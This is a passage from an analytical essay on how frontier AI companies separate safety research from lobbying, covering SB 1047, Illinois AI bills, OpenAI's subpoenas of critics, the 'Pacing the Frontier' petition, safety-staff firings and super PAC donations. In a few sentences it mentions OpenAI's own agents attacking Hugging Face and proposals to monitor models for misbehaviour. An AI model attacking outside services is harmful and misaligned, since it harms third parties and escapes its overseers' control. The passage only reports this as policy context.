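Until March 2026, Anthropic had no such separation between its lobbyists and some of its most safety-relevant research. The Frontier Red Team, which tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, was part of the policy organization under Clark, so the people who measured these dangers had the same boss as the people who described them to legislators. Clark could send a red-team researcher to brief a senator, or ask the team what a bill would do, without going through another department. The second premise is hard to apply to Anthropic in those years, although most of its safety researchers worked outside Clark's organization.

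The March reorganization moved the Frontier Red Team away from the lobbyists and into the Anthropic Institute, which includes all three of Clark's research teams. Sarah Heck, who succeeded Clark in public policy, reported to Daniela Amodei after the reorganization. She probably now reports to Cuéllar, who is responsible for policy worldwide.

Clark's research teams and Heck's lobbyists therefore no longer share a head of policy and have, at most, the company's top leadership in common. Anthropic is still less divided than OpenAI in one respect, because Clark used to run the policy team and knows how the company chooses its positions and whom to call about them. A successor from outside the company would not have this knowledge.

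Anthropic and OpenAI also placed their economists in different parts of the company. In 2026 Anthropic's were working beside the red team under a co-founder, while OpenAI's were moving from Global Affairs to Finance. eWeek contrasts OpenAI's alleged caution about job losses with repeated warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could automate much white-collar work. But Anthropic's research can also serve its lobbying. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerates the dangers to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. Sacks had his own reasons to dislike Anthropic's politics, and he was criticizing its public warnings, not a particular study. Still, a company that wants strict laws could benefit from alarming research, just as one that wants light laws benefits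 from reassuring research.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind is the clearest case of separation by design. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, oversees government affairs for search, advertising, cloud computing and AI together. He and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. DeepMind has its own policy and governance staff, and Hassabis meets heads of government, so DeepMind can speak for itself to some extent. But the lobbyists who deal with a state AI bill work for the whole company. They may trade an AI provision for something Google wants on privacy or antitrust, and no DeepMind researcher would be in a position to judge that trade.

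A disagreement between DeepMind's safety team and Google's lobbyists would be partly a conflict between a business unit and its corporate office, like those Shaffer and Hillman found in other diversified companies. There is little public evidence of how Google resolves such conflicts. Few accounts of internal fights have become public, so either DeepMind's researchers get a say privately or they do not expect one.

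Meta has a similar gap. Joel Kaplan runs its global affairs. Alexandr Wang, the founder of a data company, was put in charge of Meta's Superintelligence Labs when it set them up in 2025. Both men answered to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta's leaders have warned less about extinction than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, so there are fewer such warnings for its lobbying to contradict.

Microsoft combines lobbying with compliance more than Google or Meta does. Brad Smith, its president, oversees government affairs and the legal department, and his organization has included the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules for AI. Smith's lobbyists can easily ask the office whether Microsoft could meet a bill's requirements. The researchers who build Microsoft's models work in a different part of the company.

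### What integration achieves

OpenAI's experience suggests that putting researchers and lobbyists in the same department is a poor remedy for inconsistent company positions, even if separation causes them. OpenAI's economists worked in the same department as its lobbyists, and Cunningham complained that the two jobs had become too hard to tell apart. The arrangement may have made OpenAI more consistent while harming its research.

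Holding back results can mislead the public even if every published study is accurate and each delay has a plausible reason. Suppose a company's economists finish ten studies. Five find that AI harms workers, and five find that it helps them. The company publishes all five favorable studies and two of the unfavorable ones, and holds back the other three for further review. A legislator who reads all seven published studies will find that five, or 71 percent, are favorable, although the full set is evenly split.

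Whether research shapes lobbying or lobbying shapes research probably depends on who controls budgets, promotions and permission to publish. When the economists work in Lehane's department, they depend on its goodwill, but not the reverse. When Clark ran both policy and the Frontier Red Team, a lobbyist who wanted to play down a danger would have had to persuade a boss who had publicly expressed fear of AI. Clark's arrangement didn't guarantee honest research either, because he also had policy goals that some findings would serve better than others.

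A company could instead let its safety researchers influence its lobbying, but not the reverse. Safety researchers would see every draft position on a frontier AI bill and could attach a written objection for the decision-maker. Lobbyists would see research before publication so that they could prepare for questions, but they could not delay or edit it. The two groups would keep separate bosses. No frontier developer is known to work this way, and lobbyists would likely object that a written record of a safety team's dissent could end up in court or before a legislative committee.

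## Disputes in which researchers opposed their company's political conduct

The third premise of the separation explanation is that researchers would have chosen differently. This premise needs separate evidence, because lobbyists could exclude a company's safety researchers from every meeting about a bill and still ask the legislature for what the researchers want. No frontier developer seems to have published a poll of its researchers on a bill, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who objected in public or complained to a reporter.

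Most of this evidence comes from four disputes between 2024 and 2026, all involving OpenAI. Much less is public about Google, Meta and Microsoft, but Anthropic's role in the debate over SB 1047 is well documented because its letters about the bill are public.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted each developer of these models to adopt a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version before the legislature in July 2024, the state could sue a developer over an inadequate plan before anyone was harmed. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance on what the plans should contain.

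Anthropic objected to both features. On July 23, in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but would do so if the legislature made all of its proposed amendments. Hank Dempsey, who led its state and local policy work, signed the letter. The main requests were to:

- let companies decide what goes into their plans, and act against them before any harm only if they fail to publish or follow a plan, make false statements about it, or create an imminent risk of catastrophe
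- count a poor plan against a developer when deciding, after a catastrophe, whether it had taken reasonable care
- abolish the Frontier Model Division
- drop rules on pricing and on checking the identity of cloud computing customers
- limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements about a plan or failures to follow it
- allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident

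The longer deadline came from the frontier developer that has warned most about AI. It is the same change that the company lawyer makes in the imaginary example of the state audit bill.

In the letter, Anthropic argued partly from experience. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and applying it to one product launch had still exposed many ambiguities, so Anthropic doubted that a new state agency could write good binding rules. Making this point required experience with the policy, so Anthropic's technical staff, or executives close to them, probably contributed to the letter.

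A safety researcher might still have objected to the result, because Anthropic's version would have left most enforcement until after a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if the catastrophe would destroy the company anyway.

The legislature made many of the changes. It removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm, but kept the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. In an August 21 letter signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and the company still worried that badly written state rules for auditors could distract them from safety.

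OpenAI opposed the bill the same day. In the letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise national security questions that the federal government should handle, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Kwon thought states should limit themselves to issues like bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centers. He also listed bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, including one to give the federal AI Safety Institute congressional backing.

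Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is almost right, though Kwon's letter did mention the safety plans and the state attorney general's role in enforcing them, but only to argue that federal agencies were better placed to do such work. He could have written the letter without consulting a safety researcher.

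William Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly on its policy staff, replied a day later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly. They pointed out that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly have forced the company to show the public that it was keeping those promises.

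They also thought the threat of an exodus was contrived, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Even if its engineers moved to Texas, OpenAI would still have to comply to sell ChatGPT to Californians. They objected to waiting for Congress because its leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation.

Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of Anthropic's amendments, but they praised the company for raising specific concerns and then reconsidering the amended bill. They blamed OpenAI's opposition on Sam Altman, who they said had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once it was "on the table". They did not mention OpenAI's lobbyists. Their letter therefore supports the premise that researchers would have chosen differently, but not that leaders had no part in the choice.

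On September 9, after the bill had passed both houses, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Kwon had not denied this, and the signers disagreed with OpenAI more about whether California should act on the risks than about the risks themselves.

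Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers and, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Other signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

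OpenAI did not change its position. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, after what Brice called an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry (*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024).

A year later, when Anthropic endorsed the lighter SB 53, it criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." By then, some of the people most worried about catastrophe preferred a law with fewer requirements, so a company that asks for a weaker bill may be doing what at least some of its researchers want.

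### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode was working on SB 53, a bill the California legislature was then debating, and had criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional company.

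OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But the company also asked Calvin for all his private communications about SB 53, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered the demand as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

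OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston. He said the company in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about its restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide whether to allow the restructuring. The Decoder reported that Johnston suspected OpenAI might want to overwhelm the group with paperwork until they had decided.

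Calvin described all this on X on October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He had waited because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He worried that OpenAI was becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he thought the company could fight Musk with what was already public.

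Kwon defended the subpoenas the same day. He wrote that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a commercial competitor was working with Encode. That concern could justify asking who funded Encode, but it is a poor reason to ask for messages about a state bill. Calvin says Musk does not fund the group.

Achiam's objection is only weak evidence that researchers would have chosen a different position, because he was complaining about tactics. He thought there were many ways to "engage productively" on a bill like SB 53, but he did not say which version of it he preferred. While Newsom's office was negotiating the bill, OpenAI asked that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Achiam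 did not address this request, which Calvin thought could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected almost nobody at the company knew that things like the subpoenas were happening. If Adler was right, the researchers' silence in August and September was not a sign that they approved. That explanation does not fit senior executives, since Kwon was ready to defend the subpoenas within hours.

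Encode refused to hand over documents and, by October 10, had heard nothing more from OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Achiam's complaint changed the company's conduct, or that it was connected to his team's closure four months later or his departure in 2026.

### Two bills in Illinois

The Illinois episode began with SB 3444, a bill introduced by State Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026 that would have shielded AI developers from liability for some "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol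 and a transparency report, according to PPC Land (2026).

If a terrorist used a company's model to make a nerve agent that killed 300 people, the victims' families would have to prove under SB 3444 that the company had been reckless, had intended the harm, or had failed to publish the documents to win damages. Proving that it had been careless would not be enough.

Developers could also comply by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had asked for almost the same two options in California. This suggests that OpenAI was taking a consistent position across states, although Cunningham could have taken the idea from elsewhere.

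Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, testified in favor of SB 3444, arguing that inconsistent state laws could create friction without doing much for safety. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" and made no exception for the bill's liability shield. Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a competing bill, SB 3261, according to Munis (2026). In 2024, Anthropic had wanted liability after a catastrophe to be companies' main incentive to be careful, and SB 3444 would have removed most of that liability.

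SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed instead, would require large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and update it every year. California and New York impose similar duties, but Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Companies must also let staff report concerns anonymously, give those staff monthly updates, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

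OpenAI switched from one bill to the other in a few weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 9 | Wired reports that OpenAI supports SB 3444 |
| April 14 | Politico reports that Cunningham thinks the final bill is "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and OpenAI says it wants penalties like those in California and New York |
| Week of May 11 | Niedermeyer tells the Illinois Senate that OpenAI does not support the liability shield |
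| May, exact date unclear | OpenAI employees confront Chris Lehane at a tense meeting |
| By late May | OpenAI endorses SB 315 |
| May 27 | The Illinois House passes SB 315 |
| July 6 | Governor Pritzker signs SB 315 |

Perlo's *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* (2026) gives the date of the House vote. The vote was unanimous, and the state Senate's support was almost unanimous, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

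### Why OpenAI switched bills

Staff pressure is one possible reason. OpenAI employees were disappointed that the company had supported SB 3444, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. One employee told Transformer that staff had raised concerns with Global Affairs about some of the company's policy actions and its links to a super PAC, and had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at the May meeting. Transformer does not report how many people objected to the bill or whether they were researchers. The two technical employees it names were commenting on the super PAC.

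Criticism from outside OpenAI was louder than criticism from inside and probably started earlier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time", according to a Transformer report reprinted in Isabel Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). The policy director of another safety group said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it had polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. By mid-April, even the bill's sponsor had nearly given up on the liability shield, so it already had little chance of becoming law when OpenAI disavowed it in May.

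The timing also points more to outside criticism than to staff complaints. OpenAI was already talking about penalties like those in California and New York five days after the Wired story, but the only staff meeting with a reported date took place in May. Staff might have complained in April too, but nobody has reported it.

Lehane attributes OpenAI's support for SB 315 to reverse federalism, his strategy of getting states to pass matching laws first. He told Politico that he modeled it on data privacy, where technology companies persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws while Congress failed to pass one (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, 2026). He said OpenAI had been especially successful at shaping the California and New York laws through those states' governors.

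This strategy explains why OpenAI wanted some law in Illinois, but not the switch. Lehane counts the laws that California and New York passed in late 2025 as early successes of the strategy. If OpenAI was already following it then, Niedermeyer's testimony for SB 3444 a few months later conflicted with it, because a liability shield would have made Illinois different from both states. The strategy also does not explain why OpenAI accepted audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. He thought the company's earlier state lobbying looked "reactive and haphazard" and that Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

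Staff pressure could explain the audits better than any other part of the change, because a safety researcher is more likely than a lobbyist to care whether someone outside the company checks its work. But accepting audits was politically easy for OpenAI once nearly every legislator was ready to vote for them. Outside criticism therefore best explains why OpenAI abandoned the shield, and Lehane's strategy explains why it chose SB 315 as a replacement. Staff may have sped up the decision, but OpenAI would probably have dropped the shield without them.

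OpenAI still wanted limits on what states could do. In his July 15 post about reverse federalism, Lehane warned against "policy creep" and wrote that states should not conduct highly technical reviews because he thought federal experts could do them better. The Illinois audits fit within these limits, since the auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law. An auditor could find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was too weak to stop a catastrophe. A safety researcher might therefore have asked for more than OpenAI endorsed, such as outside tests of the models.

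### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They feared that once AI could do AI research, its abilities might improve too fast for people to understand or control. They thought competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

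The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if it became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. One tool for this might be a reliable way for the United States and China to check that neither was secretly training a more powerful model. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted to start with more domestic disclosure about how companies train frontier models and use them internally.

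At OpenAI, senior leaders and the company itself supported the petition, so it did not set researchers against the company. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, signed. So did Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and Dean Ball, who leads Strategic Futures, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company then endorsed the idea and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but Axios (2026) reported that he said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

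Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition on the day Mark Zuckerberg argued that preaching AI doom and centralizing regulation was itself more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). This is better evidence of a researcher disagreeing with company policy than anything from OpenAI in the petition. But Zuckerberg was expressing his own view, so the disagreement was between a scientist and the chief executive, and there is no sign that Meta's lobbyists caused it.

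On September 9, six weeks after the petition, Lehane published his call for mandatory national rules. He wrote that OpenAI would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development "should slow or stop". He also wanted governments to agree on how to measure progress toward AI that improves itself. These positions meet the petition's main request, at least in words, and the mandatory national rules go further than anything the signers requested.

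His most concrete plans were for companies to monitor their own models and report serious misbehavior, and he did not explain how one country could verify that another had slowed down. He also wrote that OpenAI expected to support serious safety legislation in Congress, but did not endorse a particular federal bill.

The four California bills that he endorsed have little to do with pacing:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks.
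- AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, so that AI could not as easily help someone obtain a dangerous virus.

All four bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

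Lehane's own emphasis had changed too. In his July 15 post, he worried that a patchwork of regulations would slow American companies down, and he named no circumstances in which AI development should be slowed. Between the two posts, OpenAI dealt with its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of its employees signed the petition, and Pachocki published an essay calling for "extreme caution". Lehane cited the essay, so OpenAI's chief lobbyist was using a researcher's argument. But Pachocki is also one of the company's most senior executives, and the citation is not evidence that Lehane listened to anyone more junior.

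By September, OpenAI's public position was close to what its researchers had asked for in July. It is therefore hard to argue that the researchers would have chosen differently on this issue, unless the company's lobbyists were asking for something else in private.

### Who speaks up

Fifteen OpenAI employees signed the SB 1047 letter in 2024, and 394 signed the petition in 2026, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The increase is poor evidence that opinion inside the company had changed. Employees who signed in 2024 were publicly contradicting an employer that was lobbying against the bill, whereas those who signed in 2026 were agreeing with the chief scientist on a statement the company endorsed. The company also had many more employees by 2026.

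The list of 15 signers does not show how many OpenAI researchers supported SB 1047. Suppose OpenAI had 500 researchers in 2024, an invented figure, and all 15 signers were among them. If only those 15 supported the bill, every supporter signed, but if 400 supported it, only about one supporter in 27 did.

The petition's 394 signers are just under 4 percent of the roughly 10,500 people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening the petition appeared, which gives 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the totals also include other staff, such as salespeople and lawyers. Anthropic's staff may be more worried about AI than OpenAI's, or they may have felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed.

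Former employees can speak more freely, but they are even less representative, since many left because they disagreed with the company. Saunders and Kokotajlo described how OpenAI used to make departing staff promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. According to Tech.co, OpenAI eased this policy after a public outcry. The early record is therefore missing people who would have complained but could not afford to lose the money.

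The disputes therefore support only a weak version of the third premise. Some researchers would have chosen differently on SB 1047, as would at least some OpenAI staff on SB 3444. Outsiders cannot tell whether most researchers agreed with them. An anonymous survey that asked a company's safety staff about the text of a bill before the company took a position would be much better evidence.

Such evidence may become harder to get at OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition popularized.

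CBS News (2026) reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that OpenAI says it fired the safety researchers because a thorough investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not connect the firings to METR or the attack.

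The three researchers say they acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes.

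Neither account involves a dispute over lobbying, so the firings do not show that OpenAI punishes people for opposing its position on a bill. The firings' effect on dissent depends on what the remaining staff believe. Korbak and colleagues wrote that employees could previously disagree openly and raise safety concerns, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers were fairly free to object during the disputes over Illinois and the petition. The three think their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, researchers' silence about the next bill will be even weaker evidence that they agree with the company. The three asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

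## Political donations made in a personal capacity, and the staff response

A company can also distance itself from its executives' political acts. OpenAI says it has never donated to a super PAC, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against some supporters of strict AI laws. According to OpenAI, Brockman donated in a personal capacity, not on the company's behalf. Employees pressed OpenAI to explain the connection, and a few donated to a rival super PAC.

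### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as the center of a $100 million network. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to help friendly candidates of both parties before the 2026 midterms and to oppose politicians it thought were holding back the AI industry. Piper's *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes its press release, which described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators".

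Very little of the money came directly from AI companies. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions for 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million on August 22, credited equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on September 12. The only AI company on the list, the search engine maker Perplexity, gave $100,000, or 0.2 percent of the total.

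The super PAC Leading the Future expected $25 million from the Brockmans in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), which draws on reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The Brockmans paid the first $25 million. In February 2026, the super PAC told the Times that they would pay the rest by the end of March, but they had not done so by the end of June. Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter, all from venture capital, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

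Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that the couple gave $50 million, but its figure combines their payments to Leading the Future and to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

Transformer reported that Chris Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan sister super PACs and Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. People in AI policy also believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative, to run Leading the Future with Zac Moffat. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. Lehane told WIRED that he had helped set up the super PAC but had no part in its daily operations, and that he had generally advised Brockman on political giving.

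One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big, an affiliated super PAC, began by spending $118,350 against him, and Moffat and Vlasto accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The network spent about $8.2 million in total against Bores, while groups that favor AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

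Piper found that Bores gained support after the attacks started, but he lost the June 2026 Democratic primary by about 39 percent to 35, according to the trade site Everything-PR. His side had more than twice as much money, so it is hard to tell whether the attacks hurt him.

OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act that same month, even though its president had helped pay for attacks on Bores, one of the law's authors. Transformer reported that Leading the Future also endorsed the law, which suggests that the group objected more to Bores than to the law, or that it had given up on stopping the law.

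### How OpenAI's staff responded

At their tense May meeting with Lehane, OpenAI employees asked for a clear explanation of the company's connection to the super PAC. Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting that Stan summarizes. In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending.

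On May 28, Build American AI endorsed the Illinois safety bill that OpenAI also supported, but criticized its requirement for outside audits. Gizmodo reports that the same day, in response to claims that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future, Brockman said the money had come from him and his wife.

On June 1, Jason Kwon previewed a public statement to employees, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), an account of internal Slack messages. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It denied directing Leading the Future or having "visibility into their operations", and wrote that no outside group represented its views. It also condemned astroturfing, which is making a paid campaign look like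 a spontaneous public movement.

Some staff were pleased with the statement. According to Transformer, Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, wrote that he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, thought it would be useful to show to congressional staff. This suggests that people in Congress had been mistaking the super PAC's positions for OpenAI's.

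Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and distracting people. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not promise to stop donating, and he did not announce his position publicly. In July, WIRED and Fearn were still describing a $50 million commitment. The Times reported the Slack message on September 30. For more than three months, candidates had reason to fear another $25 million that OpenAI's staff knew was probably not coming.

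It is less clear that the staff caused the change. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and Brockman mentioned the effect on colleagues. But the second payment was already late by April, before the May meeting. Earlier complaints or Brockman's doubts about how the group spent its money might explain the delay. Staff pressure is a better explanation for the cancellation than for the delay.

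When a company withdraws a letter after a protest, its leaders may not have known about the letter, but Brockman knew about his own donation. He could have learned from the protest how the super PAC was using the money or how the association was harming OpenAI, but it could not have alerted him to a position that lobbyists had taken without his knowledge.

Leading the Future could operate without the second payment. Its main super PAC had raised $75.8 million by June 30, about a third of it from the Brockmans, and was spending in at least 48 congressional races by October, according to Rozen's *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026).

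### Employees' gifts to the other side

Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026, with support from tech workers and labor unions, to oppose Leading the Future. Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026) described it as a $5 million super PAC, but according to Fearn, its filing shows only $741,778 received by June 30. The rest was presumably still a pledge or arrived later. Leading the Future's main super PAC had received about 100 times as much.

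Seven current OpenAI employees gave Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had spent four years researching ways to reduce AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of it. He told WIRED he had become concerned that this research would be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each.

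Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, and $28,000 to three candidates. His donations total $428,000, but they reflect one person's opinion. The number of employees who gave to candidates is a better sign of how widely staff shared it. Mission Local counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave Bores a total of $86,000 and 17 who gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was also running for Congress.

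These donations slightly strengthen the premise that researchers would have chosen differently from the company. Giving $5,000 is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, and the donors were opposing a group that OpenAI's own president had funded. But a few dozen donors are a tiny part of a company with thousands of employees. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors are people with strong political opinions, money and, presumably, secure jobs. The filings would not show the views of colleagues who lack any one of these.

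By October, Guardrails Alliance was campaigning against both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, according to Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI has a say in Leading the Future

Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted Transformer on May 3 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", which contradicted the account OpenAI published a month later. When Transformer later asked how he, Moffat, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto, whose super PAC funded his group.

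Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, denied that the super PAC or any of its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. If so, all the accounts of the payments could be true, since Brockman paid Leading the Future, which paid Build American AI. The super PAC's 2025 filing supports this reading because it lists no gift from OpenAI. But the filing does not cover the nonprofit's other donors, and this reading does not explain the claim that funders "have a say". Leamer ran one part of the network, so he might have known firsthand that funders had a say, or he might have assumed it. No public message or meeting note shows anyone at OpenAI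 giving the super PAC instructions.

The Campaign Legal Center also names OpenAI among the AI developers that have given to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement unless OpenAI gave only to nonprofits, which the statement does not mention, or the Center counted Brockman's money as the company's.

The network's positions are ambiguous evidence of OpenAI's influence. In 2025, the network ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. After OpenAI began endorsing state laws in 2026, Leading the Future and Build American AI became friendlier to those laws. They could have been following OpenAI, or they and OpenAI could have been reacting to the same unfriendly public. Build American AI's objection to the Illinois audits counts against the idea that OpenAI dictated its positions, because OpenAI had endorsed the bill with the audits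 in it. Andreessen Horowitz, which had long argued against state AI laws, had given as much as the Brockmans by the end of 2025 and twice as much by the following fall.

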